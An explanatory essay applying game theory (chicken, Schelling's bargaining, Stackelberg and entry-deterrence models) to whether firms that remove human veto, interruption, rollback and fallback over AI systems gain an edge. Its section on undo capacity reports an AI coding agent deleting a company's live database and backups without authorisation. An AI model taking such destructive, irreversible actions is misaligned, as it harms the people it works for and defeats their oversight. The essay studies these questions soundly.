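# Does irreversible commitment beat keeping options open, and will competition wear away the human ability to undo what AI does?

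## What is an irreversible commitment, and what is an undo?

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One of its best-known findings is that a player can sometimes do better by visibly giving up an option. An extra option never harms someone deciding alone, because they can ignore it, but it can harm someone who faces a rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains that an opponent looks at which choices a player has left, anticipates what the player will do, and acts accordingly.

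An argument about artificial intelligence (AI) builds on this finding. Firms and states that let AI systems act can choose whether to keep a way for humans to stop or reverse what those systems do. According to the argument, those that don't keep one will win, and reversibility will fade as a safeguard. Testing the argument requires some terms, many of which come from one small game.

### The game of chicken

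Two drivers, A and B, head straight at each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses. If both swerve, they tie, and if neither does, they crash. Each driver prefers winning to a tie, a tie to losing, and losing to a crash. The numbers below are arbitrary except for that order. Each cell lists A's payoff and then B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
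| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest payoff given what the other player does. A's best response is to swerve if B goes straight, since −1 is better than −10, and to go straight if B swerves. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where A wins and one where B wins, and the table doesn't determine which one occurs. These outcomes are called Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. With these numbers, each goes straight one time in ten, both average −0.1, and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash.

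Now A rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of B, as in Collins's version in *Strategic moves and commitment*. B must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, so B swerves. A gets 1 and is better off for having given up the option to steer.

Shouting "I'm not turning" changes nothing, because B can work out that A will turn if B keeps coming. At that point, A's only choices are to crash for −10 or turn for −1. This is backward reasoning, in which you start with the final decision, ask what the person making it will want at that moment, and then step back to the decision before it. A threat or promise that passes this check is credible. Others believe it because, when the time comes, carrying it out will be in the player's interest or the player will have no choice.

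A contract can make a threat credible without anyone having to destroy anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a landowner who wants the plot next door and threatens to build a stinking sewage plant unless the neighbor sells. Building the plant would hurt the landowner too, so the neighbor can ignore the threat. The landowner then signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that applies only if the neighbor's land is sold. The threat is now credible because the landowner would break the contract by not building the plant if the neighbor refuses to sell.

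Throwing out the wheel works only if B sees it go and understands what that means before choosing, and only if B minds a crash more than a defeat. If B doesn't see or understand it, A has given up the ability to turn without influencing B's choice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), retells chicken as two countries deciding whether to mobilize over territory, and adds that if humiliation is worse than war, both mobilize. Binding oneself gains nothing against a rival like that. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, both get −10.

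### The price of going back

A commitment is a step after which whoever took it either cannot change course or would lose a lot by doing so. Collins treats reversibility as all or nothing, so a reversible commitment leaves the game as if nobody had made it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, describing the economist Thomas Schelling's work, allows for degrees. A commitment still works if its maker would lose a lot by undoing it, but will not win large concessions if its maker would lose little.

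The payoffs in the table show how hard a commitment must be to reverse before it works. Suppose A can refit the wheel and turn at the last second, after B's course is clear, but loses *k* points by doing so. If B goes straight, A gets −10 for crashing or −1 − *k* for refitting and giving way, so A stays on course only if *k* is more than 9. If *k* is 12, A is as good as bound and B swerves. If *k* is 5, B drives straight on and A refits and turns, finishing on −6 instead of the −1 A would have got by simply giving way. A commitment that is too easy to reverse can therefore be worse than none. The loss from going back measures how irreversible a step is, and to win a contest, that loss has to exceed what the player would save by backing down.

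Researchers who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) also treat reversibility as a scale, for reasons unrelated to rivals. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky tool use, gives each action a graded reversibility score. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. The first class changes nothing, such as reading a file. The second is exactly reversible, such as creating a file, which the agent can delete again. The third can only be partly remedied: a sent email can be corrected, and a booked ticket can be cancelled for a fee. The fourth includes settled payments and data deleted without a backup, where no remedy exists or the remedy is too burdensome. When the user changes the plan midway, the agent has to repair the effects of what it already did and throw away some of its work. Once an action is done, a smarter agent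 cannot reduce the repair needed. Only different tools can, such as a payment service that can reverse charges.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates reversibility on a five-class scale and sets a demanding standard for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public post therefore doesn't count. Of 536 tools that agents can call, the paper puts 333 in the most harmless class and 115 in the least reversible. These draft ratings are shaky. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, 75 matched the draft and 67 came out less reversible. The count also doesn't show how often agents use these tools. Even so, irreversible actions don't look rare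 among the things agents can do.

### Four parts of an undo

Undo capacity is people's practical ability to stop, reverse or replace what an AI system does. It has four parts: veto, interruption, rollback and fallback. An accident in April 2026 involved all four. A coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job for PocketOS, which provides management software to rental businesses, when it deleted the company's live database and its backups.

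A *veto* is a human decision that must come before an action takes effect. PocketOS had none before its database was deleted. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, complained that a single command to the hosting company, Railway, could wipe a storage volume and its backups with no confirmation step. A rule that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes would be a veto. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described such a rule at Amazon, but Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false.

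*Interruption* means stopping an action while it is under way. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds and was followed by a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Even with a stop button, a person who has only nine seconds to notice a deletion is unlikely to stop it in time.

*Rollback* is restoring the earlier state after an action has taken effect. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway first indicated it could not recover the data, then did recover it, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through the company's dashboard, but the same deletion sent through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours. The same command went from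 irreversible to reversible because a supplier changed a setting, so an AI action that cannot be undone today is not necessarily irreversible by nature.

Few agent systems have rollback built in. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, ranks it as the rarest capability and finds it even rarer for effects on the outside world, such as payments. Rollback can also do damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file erased anything a colleague had added since the agent's edit.

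*Fallback* is the staff, skills and systems needed to do the work again without the AI. TechSpot reported that PocketOS was rebuilding what it could by hand before it got the data back. A company can do this only while it still has people who know how.

### Irreversible acts that bind nobody

Everyone at PocketOS believed for a while that the agent had done something irreversible. The agent had destroyed something, but it had not tied the company to any future course of action, so no competitor had a reason to act differently, and none gave way. Similarly, when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the firm loses the money but is otherwise as free as before to decide what it does next.

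A commitment removes later choices or makes them harder to take, and it helps the party making it when a rival sees this and adjusts. An irreversible act can be a commitment, as with the steering wheel, but many irreversible acts are not. The sewage contract, meanwhile, commits its signer before anyone has built anything.

Switching off a human veto is a weak commitment by this standard. If a manager can switch it back on tomorrow with almost no effort or expense, a rival who knows this can wait. A firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work and stopped maintaining the old systems has lost its fallback, and going back may be hard or expensive enough to bind it. Being bound helps the firm only if it is in a contest where this makes someone else back off.

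A firm may also drop the undo simply to save time and money. Suppose an insurer lets an AI pay claims without a human check and settles them in a minute, while its competitors take a week. The insurer may win customers even if no competitor backs down. This is an *operating advantage*, a gain in speed or cost that does not depend on the rival's response. A *strategic advantage* comes from changing what the rival chooses to do. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the rival never finds out how the firm works. The insurer would still be faster and spend less, but a driver in a game of chicken who removes the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver doesn't know.

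An investment can be a mistake operationally and still be profitable because of how competitors respond to it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes work from the late 1970s by the economists Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit on firms that build an expensive plant with low running costs. The plant can raise the firm's average cost, but competitors see that the firm is now bound to produce a lot, so they compete less aggressively.

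### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument about AI can go into four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Commitment wins contests.** Game theory gives the conditions under which this holds. Laboratory experiments and the record of wars and business rivalries show how often real people meet them.
2. **AI that acts without an undo gives its owner such a commitment, or else an operating advantage.** For the commitment, the evidence has to come from rivals: whether they notice that the undo is missing, believe it, and change course. Military policy and experiments with bargaining AI agents bear on that. For the operating advantage, it has to come from inside firms, in hours saved and money spent, with the cost of accidents like the one at PocketOS on the other side of the ledger.
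3. **Competition spreads what wins.** This is a claim about selection pressure, the tendency of competition to make the better-performing type more common whether or not anyone intends it. Models can show when it works, and the history of markets that had to choose between final and reversible transactions can show whether it did.
4. **So undo capacity disappears.** This follows only if nothing else pays for keeping it. Laws, insurers and wary customers might, so the evidence here is what those forces do, and how many firms and armies still have a working veto, interruption, rollback and fallback as time goes on.

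Much of the argument depends on the "or else" in step 2. If the gain is only an operating advantage, step 1 and the game of chicken are irrelevant. The question is then whether the burden of keeping an undo outweighs the accidents it prevents, and reducing that burden would weaken the whole argument. If the gain is strategic, making the undo easier does not help, because a player trying to look committed has to get rid of any easy way back.

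## Why can giving up an option make a player better off?

Thomas Schelling came to this question through his work on foreign aid. In 1948 he joined the Marshall Plan, the American program for rebuilding Western Europe, and spent the next few years working on negotiations between allies. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, shows that this work, more than the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, prompted Schelling's essay on how a negotiator can gain by having fewer options. He applied the idea to military problems later, after spending the summer of 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a defense research institute.

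In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asks what determines the price when two people haggle. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept anything above $15,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. But whatever price they settle on, at least one of them would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other knows it. So the house's value to each of them doesn't determine the price, and being richer or cleverer doesn't reliably help either. Schelling's answer was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ..."

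### A bet against paying more

The buyer would like to pay $16,000 for the house. Claiming that this is the limit won't work, because the seller knows it isn't. So the buyer makes it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to them. The seller can see this and has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

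The forfeit has to be large enough. If it were only $1,000, the seller could hold out for $18,500 and the buyer would pay, since a total of $19,500 is still better than losing the house. If it were $4,000 or more, any price above $16,000 would bring the total above $20,000, so the buyer would walk away.

Schelling also noticed a flaw in the scheme. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party does better by accepting, and then the haggling starts again. To prevent this, the buyer needs to bet with someone the seller can't easily reach, or with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much. Schelling imagined institutions that would specialize in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating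 them.

A rival will look for every way a firm could still reverse its actions, including ways that other people control. A firm that has given up its own means of reversing an AI system's actions may still have a supplier who can reverse them, as PocketOS turned out to have. A competitor who knows about the supplier has less reason to back down.

### An agent who cannot say yes

The buyer can get the same result by sending someone else. In Schelling's version, a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, arguing with the agent is pointless. The agent doesn't need to be brave or persuasive, because the board cannot change the instructions in time.

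Schelling saw governments and unions doing much the same. An American administration that is free to make the best deal it can may concede because its partners believe it would rather do so than break off the talks. If a statute fixes its position and Congress won't reconvene in time to amend it, its partners have to take that position as given. Union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may convince their members that anything much below $2 would be a failure. Management then sees that the leaders would lose control of the union, or their posts, if they accepted less.

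An agent can also help by having different stakes from the person it represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over an accident claim more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has to protect its reputation for the next claim. An AI system that bargains on fixed instructions would resemble the agent with the absent board if nobody could overrule it in time and the other side knew that.

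Being unable to comply can also protect people from threats, because there is no point in threatening someone who can't do what you demand. Schelling's examples include time locks on bank vaults, trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing recorded grades.

Giving up an option can help one player without hurting another. Companies benefit from having a legal right to be sued, for example, because a company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts. When both players want the same outcome, being able to give up options may be enough, even if neither player does it. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, modeled two players who can pay a small cost to delete some of their own options before a game begins. In one such game, the stag hunt, both players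 do best by cooperating, but each risks a poor result if the other doesn't. The model predicts only the outcome that is best for both, and the players can reach it without deleting anything. A player who keeps all her options shows that she expects cooperation, since otherwise she would have paid to force it. The result doesn't hold for games in general, and it doesn't cover contests where one side's gain is the other's loss.

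### A contest over quantity

Competing firms usually want different outcomes, and a standard economic model shows how much a commitment is worth to them. Firms A and B sell the same product. The price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If A makes *a* units and B makes *b*, A's profit is *a*(120 − *a* − *b*).

An extra unit earns A the going price but lowers the price of all A's other units by 1. A should therefore expand until the price equals its own output, which happens at *a* = 60 − *b*/2. By the same reasoning, B's best output is 60 − *a*/2. If they choose at the same time, neither wants to change its output only when both produce 40. The price is then 40 and each earns 1,600. Economists call this Cournot competition.

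Now suppose A chooses its output first, B sees the choice, and A cannot change it afterwards. This is the Stackelberg, or leader-and-follower, version. A knows that B will respond to an output of *a* by producing 60 − *a*/2. The price will then also be 60 − *a*/2, so A's profit will be *a*(60 − *a*/2), which is highest at *a* = 60. B produces 30, the price drops to 30, and A earns 1,800 while B earns 900.

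A's gain depends on B cutting back from 40 to 30. If B had stayed at 40, perhaps because it never learned of A's decision, the price would have been 20 and A would have earned only 1,200.

Now suppose A can cut its output later at no charge. If B has settled on 30, A would rather make 45 than 60, because the price would rise to 45 and A would earn 2,025. But B can work this out too. If B expects A to make 45, B will make 37.5, A's best response to that is 41.25, and the adjustments continue until both are back at 40. B never believes that A will make 60, so A earns 1,600.

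| | A makes | B makes | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| A cannot go back on 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| A can go back, and B doesn't foresee it | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |
| A can go back, and B foresees it | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Having the undo leaves A 200 worse off and B 700 better off. The undo works perfectly and is free to use, but A loses money because B knows A has it.

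A can end up with less than 1,600, because that figure assumes each firm fixes its final output without seeing the other's. If B can fix its output for good while A's is still open, B becomes the leader. B then makes 60, A's best response is to make 30, and A ends up with 900.

### How much freedom has to go?

Suppose instead that A must pay a charge to cut its output, much as refitting the wheel carried a penalty in chicken. If B makes 30, A gains 225 before the charge by cutting from 60 to 45, so A stays at 60 if the charge is more than 225. B might still make 40 in the hope of pushing A back, and A would then gain 400 before the charge by cutting from 60 to 40. If the charge is between 225 and 400, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. A's position is secure only if the charge is above 400.

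A also doesn't have to rule out every kind of change. Its position is at risk because it could cut output, so committing to a minimum is enough. If A can only promise to make at least 50, it will make exactly 50, B will make 35, and A will earn 1,750. A maximum of 60 would not help A, because both firms would still make 40. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) study leaders who can narrow their choices but cannot commit to a single one. When the available commitments divide the leader's options into ranges without gaps, the leader earns at least the lowest profit it could get if both players chose at once, and at most what it would earn if it could commit to a single choice. When the commitments allow sets with gaps, such as "very little or a lot, but nothing in between," a leader can do worse than if it had no power to commit. A leader who is free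 to decline every commitment can avoid that loss.

The ability to undo an action hurts its owner in a contest only if it lets the owner give in. Being able to restore a database that an AI agent deleted by mistake does not give a firm a way to retreat from a market. Correcting errors and retreating may rely on the same mechanisms, but they don't have to, and a firm can gain by keeping the ability to correct errors while giving up the ability to retreat.

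### Keeping a newcomer out

An established firm would often prefer that no rival follow it into the market. Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, retrace how economists worked out when it can keep rivals out. Economists first thought a low price would deter newcomers, but a firm can change its price once a newcomer arrives, so the price before entry need not reveal anything about competition afterward. In 1977 Michael Spence proposed that firms could deter entry by building capacity, which is hard to reverse. He assumed that an incumbent would run its plant at full capacity if a newcomer appeared. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, published as an article in 1980, asked whether the incumbent would want to do so. Running at full capacity might hurt the incumbent too, and then the threat isn't credible, because a newcomer can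 foresee that the incumbent won't carry it out. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of course notes from AUEB, attributes Spence's finding that firms hold idle capacity to this flaw in his assumption.

Adding a building cost to the quantity contest shows the difference. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 30 to build and nothing to run, and a newcomer must pay another 450 to enter. The incumbent builds 50 units and can't recover the money. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent will use all 50, because running them costs nothing. The newcomer's best response is to build 20 units, which brings the price to 50 and earns it 400 after building costs. That doesn't cover the 450, so it stays out. The incumbent sells its 50 units at 70 and earns 2,000 after building costs. With no threat of entry, it would have built 45 units and earned 2,025, so keeping the newcomer out cost it only 25.

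Building more would not make the threat stronger. If entry cost only 250, the incumbent might build 70 units and threaten to run them all, which would leave the newcomer 100 before its entry cost. But once the newcomer was in, the incumbent would do best by running 50 and leaving 20 idle. The newcomer would again earn 400 before its entry cost, and this time entry would be worthwhile.

If the incumbent can resell its capacity for what it paid, using each unit means giving up the 30 a buyer would pay for it. The incumbent therefore chooses its output as if it had not yet built any capacity. If the newcomer enters, each firm makes 30 units, the price is 60, and the newcomer earns 900, well above the entry cost of 450. The newcomer therefore enters, and the option to resell reduces the incumbent's profit from 2,000 to 900.

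Plants also wear out, and a plant near the end of its life hardly binds its owner. Eaton and Lipsey (1980), in *Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers*, argue that how well capital keeps rivals out depends critically on how long it lasts. In their models, a firm that wants to hold its position often has to choose more durable equipment, replace it sooner or maintain it better than would minimize its costs, so staying committed this way is a recurring expense.

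Judd (1985), in *Credible Spatial Preemption*, studied firms that try to keep rivals out by filling a market with their own products. Suppose one firm sells both tea and coffee, and a newcomer starts selling identical coffee. Competition drives the price of coffee down to cost, so the incumbent no longer profits from it. Cheap coffee also draws customers away from the incumbent's tea. The incumbent can stop this by withdrawing its own coffee, which lets the newcomer raise the price. If withdrawing is cheap, the incumbent will do it, and a newcomer who foresees this has a reason to enter. Judd finds that a monopoly is less likely to survive when the products are close substitutes, when leaving costs little, and when rivals selling the same product compete fiercely.

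Even when exit is cheap, an incumbent can sometimes deter entry. Murooka (2010), in *Credible Spatial Preemption Revisited in Entry-Exit Game*, places stores around a circle and lets the incumbent close some of them after the newcomer picks a spot. At some entry costs, an incumbent that can build five or more stores keeps the newcomer out because it would keep at least two of them open. *The Effect of Exit on Entry Deterrence*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, finds that the possibility of exit makes some deterrence strategies completely ineffective and improves others.

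A threat can also be credible without any irreversible investment. *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition* (Wilson, 1987) reviews models in which newcomers suspect, even slightly, that an incumbent enjoys a price war. An incumbent that doesn't enjoy one may still fight the first newcomer, at a loss, to keep the suspicion alive and discourage the next. It could stop at any time, but it keeps fighting because its reputation will be valuable in later encounters. A firm with many future rivals may therefore be able to deter them while keeping the option to back down.

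Wilson acknowledges that the models in this literature assume very rational players who share a great deal of knowledge about the game, and that small changes in what each player knows can overturn the results. Wilson also says that people on opposite sides of a policy dispute can build models to justify almost any prediction, and cites an experiment by Isaac and Smith that found no predatory pricing in conditions where theory would predict it. The calculations above show that an undo can be harmful, but not how often.

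### Managers who want the wrong thing

A firm can bind itself through the people it hires. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions owners who gain by sending a manager with limited powers to negotiate, and it sees similar logic in independent central banks. Businesses and unions set prices and wages according to the monetary policy they expect, so voters can be better off if the person in charge of that policy has different preferences from theirs. In the 1980s economists applied this idea, known as strategic delegation, to competition between firms. According to *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, Vickers found in 1985 that owners who care only about profit can earn more by hiring managers who pursue something else, and two other papers developed this paradox in 1987.

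In the quantity contest, suppose A's owner rewards the manager for profit plus 30 for every unit sold, and lowers the manager's base pay so that the total wage bill stays the same. Both firms choose output at the same time. A's manager now wants to make 60 units if B makes 30, and B's best response to 60 is 30. A's owner earns 1,800, the same as if A had chosen first.

B has to know about the contract, and A's owner must not be able to override it. An owner who can step in at the last minute will want to cut output to 45, B will expect that, and each firm will again earn 1,600. If the manager were an AI system, a human veto over its output decisions would have the same effect.

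B's owner can hire such a manager too. If both owners choose their bonuses with this in mind, each sets a bonus of 24 per unit. Each firm then makes 48, the price falls to 24, and both earn 1,152, less than the 1,600 they would have earned with ordinary managers. An owner who went back to an ordinary manager alone would earn even less, 1,024. Bagwell and Wolinsky work through the same arithmetic with two governments that subsidize their exporters. Each country gains from its subsidy if the other doesn't respond, but both are worse off when both subsidize. Customers benefit in either case because they pay less.

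### Rivals who follow instead of yielding

All the gains so far depend on a rival who does less when the other side does more. Firms that compete on price tend to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices. Suppose each firm's sales equal 120 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, again with no costs. When both choose at once, they charge 80 and earn 6,400 each. If A irreversibly commits to a price of 70, B lowers its price to 77.5 and A earns about 6,210, which is less than it would have earned without the commitment.

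A can still gain a little by committing to a higher price. If it fixes its price at 86, B raises its own to 81.5 and A earns about 6,430. But B earns about 6,640, so in this contest following is better than leading, and neither firm has reason to rush to commit first.

The same reversal appears when owners delegate decisions to managers. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) finds that owners push managers to produce more than the profit-maximizing amount when firms compete on quantity, and to hold back output when firms compete on price. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) finds that delegation moves the outcome closer to perfect competition when firms compete on quantity and closer to collusion when they compete on price.

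Anyone who argues that commitment wins therefore has to show which way the rival will react. For military rivals, Wilson thought a realistic model would probably resemble the price contest, in which each side's best level of arms rises with the other's. In that case, a state that visibly committed to building more weapons would face a better-armed rival.

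## When does keeping the option open win instead?

In the quantity contest, firm A earned 1,800 by fixing its output first, compared with 1,600 when both firms chose at once. That result depended on the generous assumptions that firm B saw A's decision perfectly, that nobody could cancel it, that B produced less when A produced more, and that both firms knew exactly how strong demand would be. If any of these assumptions fails, A may do better by staying flexible.

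### A rival who cannot quite see

Schelling called a loud declaration "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand what it commits the speaker to. Negotiators who stake their reputation on a demand need an audience that learns both the demand and the final deal, so an opponent who has no such audience may insist on secret talks. Commitment also leads to deadlock if it demands more than the opponent can concede.

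In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the leader's advantage. A small game in Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) shows why. The leader chooses a large or a moderate output, and the follower then yields or holds firm. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, in German marks.

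| | Follower yields | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes large | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader goes moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower who sees the leader's choice will yield to a large output but not to a moderate one. The leader therefore compares 4.80 with 3.20 and chooses the large output.

Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. Unless the players randomize, the only equilibrium is for the leader to go moderate and the follower to hold firm, which gives the leader 3.20, the same as if both had chosen at the same moment. A follower who is certain that the leader goes moderate dismisses any report of "large" and always holds firm, so the leader's best choice is to go moderate. Going large is not an equilibrium, because a follower who is certain of it would treat a report of "moderate" as a mistake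 and always yield, and the leader would then prefer to go moderate and collect 6.40.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomize. In one such equilibrium of this game, the leader goes large 99 times in 100. The follower yields to every report of "large." A report of "moderate" is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the follower yields to about half of these reports. The leader then averages 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria selects this one.

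How far this reply extends depends on the game. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives when the noise is small. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of games where the value of a commitment depends on prices that other people set, and where this result fails.

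Huck and Müller tested the question on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. With perfect reports, 15 of 20 leaders went large in the first round and 14 in the fifth. With 1% errors, the number rose from 13 to 19, and with 10% errors, it rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with 10% errors, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. In the games with noise, followers received 212 reports of "large" and held firm after only 16 of them. Leaders went large more often as they learned that followers mostly trusted the reports.

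The experiment is good evidence that a little random error doesn't destroy a commitment's value. But the errors came from numbered chips drawn from an urn, and the players knew the odds. A company often learns about a rival's commitments from the rival's own announcements, which may be misleading.

Commitment can also lose its value because checking an announcement takes effort. A follower who is sure of what the leader has done won't bother to check. But if nobody checks, the leader has no reason to go through with a commitment that only helps when a rival sees it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if looking takes even a little effort, both sides get the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were invisible. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, and it can keep its value even among rational players. Pelosse (2024),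 in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how much effort to put into getting a precise signal, and finds an equilibrium with randomized choices that fully preserves the value of commitment.

A human veto over an AI system is harder for competitors to observe than a factory. They usually can't see who is allowed to overrule a pricing algorithm, for example, or whether that has changed recently.

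### Commitments that come undone

In the quantity contest, a manager's sales bonus helped the owner only if the owner couldn't override the manager. Being able to replace the contract in secret removes the benefit just as being able to override the manager does, because the rival will expect the owner to do it.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that contracts rivals cannot observe cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between owner and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically don't hold. When they don't, terms that an owner writes only to motivate an agent or share risk may also commit the agent against rivals.

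With AI, too, an operating advantage could make a strategic commitment more believable as a side effect. If a firm removes a human check because the check is slow and expensive, a rival who knows this has reason to believe that it is gone and will stay gone, since the firm would lose money by bringing it back. A firm that removed the check only to intimidate the rival would have a reason to restore it in secret.

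Open renegotiation can also undo a commitment. The seller could pay the third party to cancel the house buyer's bet, because the forfeit would only pass from one person to another. Schelling called this a "transfer cost," as opposed to a "real cost" that no agreement can remove. Similarly, a firm that promises its AI supplier a penalty for bringing back human control could later negotiate its way out. But if the firm has dismissed its trained staff, it would have to hire and train new people whatever the supplier agreed to.

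A commitment can also fail because it takes too long to become final. Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, retell a case from the market for titanium dioxide, where a typical plant took at least four years from decision to start-up. Du Pont had begun a large expansion, but before it was complete, its rival Kerr-McGee introduced its own investment plans, and Du Pont had to revise its plans. Sony did better against Philips in compact discs, because Philips decided whether to build an American plant only after Sony's was fully operational.

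In Dewit and Leahy's model, if an investment is in place as soon as a firm chooses it, one of two identical firms may lead while the other waits. If the firms first choose when to invest and only later fix how much, they either both invest early or both wait, and early investment is mainly a way to avoid falling behind.

### Rivals who push back

Whether a visible commitment helps also depends on how rivals respond to aggression. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) distinguish *strategic substitutes* from *strategic complements*. With substitutes, a firm's best response to a more aggressive rival is to be less aggressive, as in the quantity contest. With complements, its best response is to be more aggressive too, as when firms answer price cuts with price cuts.

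The difference can decide whether a firm wants its rival to know that it has cut costs. Suppose that in the same quantity and price contests, each unit initially costs both firms 30 to make. A then finds a way to cut its own cost to zero, perhaps by letting an AI system act without human approval. The table shows what A earns before paying for the new system.

| | Before the saving | B doesn't know of it | B knows of it |
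|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity contest | 900 | 2,025 | 2,500 |
| Price contest | 4,900 | 7,225 | 7,056 |

In the quantity contest, B cuts its output from 30 to 20 when it learns of A's lower cost, which earns A another 475. In the price contest, B lowers its price from 100 to 96 and A loses 169, so A would rather keep the saving secret. If the new system cost 2,200, A would make money on it in the price contest only if B didn't find out about the saving. In both contests, most of A's gain comes from the lower cost itself, whether or not B learns of it.

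Firms that compete on price can invest too little. Bulow and colleagues find that with strategic complements, firms hold back on fixed costs for strategic reasons. They contrast this with earlier studies that emphasized excess capacity and looked at how to discourage newcomers rather than how to coexist with established competitors.

*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) gave the possibilities names that economists still use. An investment makes a firm "tough" if it hurts the rival and "soft" if it helps the rival. The table, adapted from lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), shows whether a firm that expects its rival to stay in the market should invest more or less than it would if the rival couldn't see the investment.

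| | The investment makes the firm tough | The investment makes the firm soft |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals back off (substitutes) | More ("top dog") | Less ("lean and hungry") |
| Rivals respond in kind (complements) | Less ("puppy dog") | More ("fat cat") |

If the firm wants to keep a newcomer out, it should look tough in either kind of contest, because the newcomer will enter only if it expects to make a profit. The same investment can therefore help the firm against a company that is still deciding whether to enter but hurt it against one that will stay in the market regardless.

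Firms that set prices can be in either kind of contest. Hamilton, Bontems and Lepore (2013), in *Oligopoly Intermediation, Relative Rivalry, and the Mode of Competition*, model middlemen who compete for both supplies and customers. The middlemen's prices are strategic complements if competition is equally intense on both sides, but strategic substitutes if it is much more intense on one side.

Moving second can even be an advantage in contests where, in theory, the first mover has no reason to commit. In *Competing for market shares*, Hoertnagl (2019) found that second movers did better in laboratory contests between equal players. First movers had to guess how their opponent would respond, and the opponent's investment could then decide the outcome.

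### What a firm can learn by waiting

So far both firms have known what demand would be. Now suppose that in the quantity contest with no production costs, the demand figure of 120 is only an average. The actual figure is *D*, and its standard deviation, which measures how widely it varies, is *s*. B learns *D* before choosing its output. A can either fix its output before learning *D* or wait and choose at the same time as B.

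If A commits to 60, B produces (*D* − 60)/2 and the price is also (*D* − 60)/2. A earns 60 times that price, or 30(*D* − 60). Since *D* averages 120, A expects 30 × 60 = 1,800. This is the same as without uncertainty, as long as demand never falls below 60.

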